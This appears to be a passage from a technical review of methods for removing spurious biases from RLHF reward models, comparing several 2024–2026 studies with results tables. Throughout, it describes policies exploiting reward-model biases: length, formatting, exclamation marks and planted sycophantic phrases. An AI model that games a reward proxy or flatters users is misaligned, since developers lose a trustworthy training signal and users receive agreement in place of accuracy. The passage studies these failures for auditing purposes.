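In one test, the researchers planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly in winning responses. After reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7% of test prompts. The basic penalty reduced that share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%. But in a test on film reviews, the conditional penalty lowered average accuracy at classifying sentiment from about 74% to 59%, while the basic penalty raised it to 88%.

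Another experiment corrected for many demographic groups at once. The table shows how strongly three characteristics affected the trained policies' decisions on questions designed to reveal implicit discrimination.

| Characteristic | Ordinary reward model | Basic penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.181 | 0.070 | 0.264 |
| Race | 0.230 | 0.213 | 0.181 |
| Age | 0.261 | 0.036 | 0.060 |
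| Average | 0.224 | 0.107 | 0.158 |

The conditional penalty lowered the average effect of the listed features, but the effect of gender rose by almost half. Wang, Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the rise could be chance. Even so, an auditor should report each feature separately, because an average can hide an increase in one of them.

### Editing neurons for five biases

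Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct a trained reward model for five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of a response's words that also appear in the prompt. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with each feature across 500 examples. When the reward model scores a new response, they replace each of those neurons' activations with that neuron's median. This would give the controlled direct effect of the response's content if the chosen neurons carried all of the five features' influence and nothing else.

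The developer has to choose how many neurons to edit for each feature. Seven options for each of five features give 16,807 combinations. Shinoda and colleagues tried 100 of them, using a search algorithm that concentrates on promising settings. They chose the settings on the same 500 examples they had used to find the neurons. The search selected 21,500 neurons in one reward model, GRM (1.7% of the total), but only 1,900 in another, FsfairX (less than 0.1%).

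The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on RewardBench pairs in which the better response has less of the feature. A bias towards the feature would lower accuracy on these pairs. The last column shows the length curve of Huang and colleagues, which corrects only for length.

| Feature | GRM, edited neurons | FsfairX, edited neurons | FsfairX, length curve |
|---|---|---|---|
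| Length | +0.1 | +0.1 | +8.0 |
| Paragraph breaks | −1.1 | −0.7 | +11.4 |
| Overlap with the prompt | +0.4 | +0.8 | +3.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | +1.0 | +7.2 |
| Bold text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On FsfairX, the correction for one feature had a much larger effect than the correction for five, probably because several of the other features correlate with length. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers, the curve raised accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% when the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% when the better answer did. Editing neurons changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point in either case. Shinoda and colleagues accurately say that their method avoids this trade-off, but on FsfairX it did so mostly by changing very little.

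The corrections also interact. Accuracy on the paragraph-break pairs fell with both reward models, yet leaving the paragraph neurons unedited in FsfairX gave the trained policy a length-controlled win rate of 38.2% instead of 39.5%. Leaving the overlap neurons unedited raised the win rate to 40.0%. These differences are small, and Shinoda and colleagues leave this interaction to future work.

Unlike most studies of corrections, this one measured all its listed features after optimisation. The researchers used each reward model to label pairs of responses, then trained Google's language model Gemma-2-9B on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not need reinforcement learning. The table gives averages per response for the policies trained with GRM.

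| Reward model used for the labels | Length | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 1,323 | 7.8 | 0.42 | 14.8 |
| Uncorrected | 1,538 | 8.6 | 0.50 | 21.2 |
| Length penalty | 1,194 | 7.6 | 0.66 | 18.3 |
| Length curve | 1,446 | 8.4 | 0.62 | 20.0 |
| Edited neurons | 1,511 | 7.9 | 0.49 | 20.1 |

Both length corrections made the policy use more exclamation marks, although an auditor who inspected only the labelled pairs would have expected it to use fewer. Among pairs that differed in exclamation marks, the preferred response had more of them 68% of the time without a correction and 59% of the time with the length penalty. The policy's increase was about one extra mark in every six to eight responses, and it did not occur with FsfairX, so it is a modest example of off-target drift.

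Editing neurons caused no such rise. It removed nearly all of the paragraph breaks that training had added, but only about an eighth of the added length and a sixth of the added bold text. Shinoda and colleagues also suggest that the method can reduce biases outside the list, but their evidence is very weak because it comes from one answer, in which the corrected policy used fewer bullet points than the uncorrected policy. The correction would miss a hidden feature if the neurons that encode it do not correlate with any of the five listed features.

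### Using a benchmark in place of a list

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes a method that requires a benchmark that exposes the biases, but no measure of each feature. The method estimates how each preference pair affects the reward model's errors on the benchmark, then gives more weight to pairs that reduce the errors and less to pairs that increase them. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, compared with a reported gain of 13.2 for SteerRM, the closest published method. Weights calculated with a 9-billion-parameter model also worked for versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters.

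Overall accuracy on RM-Bench stayed about the same. That figure is an average of the easy, normal and hard parts, so the other two parts probably lost about 14 points between them. The method may have much the same trade-off as the length curve.

This correction misses a hidden feature if the benchmark does not vary it. The correction also lowered the reward model's accuracy on a safety subset of RM-Bench. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced that side effect to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation. This kind of tracing is an advantage of working with individual pairs, but someone has to notice the side effect first.

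### Pairing responses with other prompts

*RRM*, by Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), is an early method that needs no list of features. It adds training pairs that include responses to other prompts, similar to the mismatched prompts used as a negative control in an audit. A response written for the prompt is labeled better than one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts are labeled a tie. In the added pairs, bold text is about as common among losing responses as among winning ones, so rewarding it does little to help a reward model predict the labels.

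The method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained with the new reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5%, up from 33.5%, and wrote responses that were 29% shorter. Much of this gain may come from correcting for length, since a policy trained with ODIN, which corrects only for length, reached 48.3%. The ODIN policy scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

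Liu and colleagues assume that spurious features do not depend on the prompt, but sycophancy does. A response that endorses the user's opinion suits that user's prompt and few others, so in the added pairs the endorsement looks like relevance. A bonus for triple spaces would also violate the assumption if the bonus changed sign between topics.

Even a feature that does not depend on the prompt could survive, because the 2.4 million training pairs include the original 700,000, with their biases intact. A flexible reward model could learn to reward bold text only when both responses suit the prompt, as they nearly always do during optimisation. In one experiment that offers some reassurance, the researchers planted the opening "Sure, here is the response:" in some winning responses. Best-of-N selection then chose responses with that opening less often with the new reward model than with the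 ordinary one.

### Splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), divides a reward model's internal representation of a response into a causal part of 128 numbers and a non-causal part of 512. The score depends only on the causal part. A second predictor learns to predict the vote from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation so that this predictor fails. Other terms in the training objective limit how much information each part holds and require the two together to reproduce the original representation.

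The paper proves that such a split can isolate the true causes of the reward, but the proof needs data from several environments. Spurious features must vary between environments, while the causes of the reward keep the same effect and the causal part keeps the same distribution. The training objective does not use environments. It removes information about the vote from the non-causal part, whether that information concerns quality or length. If voters favour length everywhere in the data, nothing in the objective identifies length as spurious, so it could end up in the causal part.

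The results are better than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues planted the opening "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of winning responses and 20% of losing ones, so it strongly predicted the vote. On test pairs with the opening added at random, the ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than a version trained on clean data. For the split model, the difference was only 1.7 points. The limits on information seem to matter most, since removing them lowered the split model's accuracy on these pairs from 70.6% to 46.0%.

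The split model also responded more reliably to quality. When the researchers replaced the final answer of a correct mathematics solution with a wrong one, the split model lowered the solution's score 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the ordinary model. Policies trained with the split model answered 74.0% of familiar types of mathematics problems correctly, while those trained with the ordinary model answered 67.8% correctly and those trained with the best alternative 72.5%.

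Its average score hardly changed with length, but that test pooled answers to different questions, which can hide a length bias among answers to the same question.

### Using disagreement between annotators

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, state more explicitly what their guarantees require. Their first theorem applies when the developer can name and measure the spurious feature. It shows how to recover everything in the text that is statistically independent of that feature, provided that the feature affects the rest of the spurious content strongly enough. If the feature is length and good answers tend to be longer, the method by design discards the part of quality that varies with length.

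The second theorem requires several annotators but no named features. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of hidden factors, and the method recovers the factors that all annotators use. If one annotator rewards accuracy, clarity and length, and another rewards accuracy, clarity and humour, the method keeps accuracy and clarity.

The shared factors equal quality only when every annotator uses every genuine factor and no spurious factor influences all of them. Both conditions are doubtful for preference data. If one annotator cannot judge whether code is correct, correctness is no longer a shared factor and the method may drop it. If all annotators prefer longer responses, the method would count length as part of quality. In the MultiPref data described earlier, experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo all favoured verbose responses, so adding more kinds of annotator would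 not necessarily help.

The experiments test only the version with a named feature. On data with a planted sycophantic phrase, the method's lowest accuracy across test sets was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for the invariance penalty. These reward models used BERT, a small language model from 2018, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

### Which features the studies checked after optimisation

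| Method | How the policy was optimised | Style or bias features measured in its responses |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance penalty | Reinforcement learning | The feature that each experiment targeted |
| Edited neurons | DPO | The five listed features |
| Reweighted pairs | No policy optimised | None |
| Responses to other prompts | DPO and best-of-N | Length and the planted opening |
| Split representation | Reinforcement learning | None |
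| Shared factors | No policy optimised | None |

None of these studies measured stated confidence or refusals, so none could have detected a rise in confidence like the one that followed the length penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' training experiment. The studies whose methods don't use a list of features make the broadest claims, but they measured only length and one planted phrase in the policies' responses.

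A developer can test such a claim by planting a feature that breaks the method's assumption. For *RRM*, this could be a bonus for agreeing with the opinion in the prompt, which is a harder test than a fixed opening phrase. For the method based on shared factors, it could be a preference added to every annotator's votes. The split model's scores have already passed a fairly hard test, so the next step would be to optimise a policy against the model trained on the planted opening and count how often the policy uses that opening.
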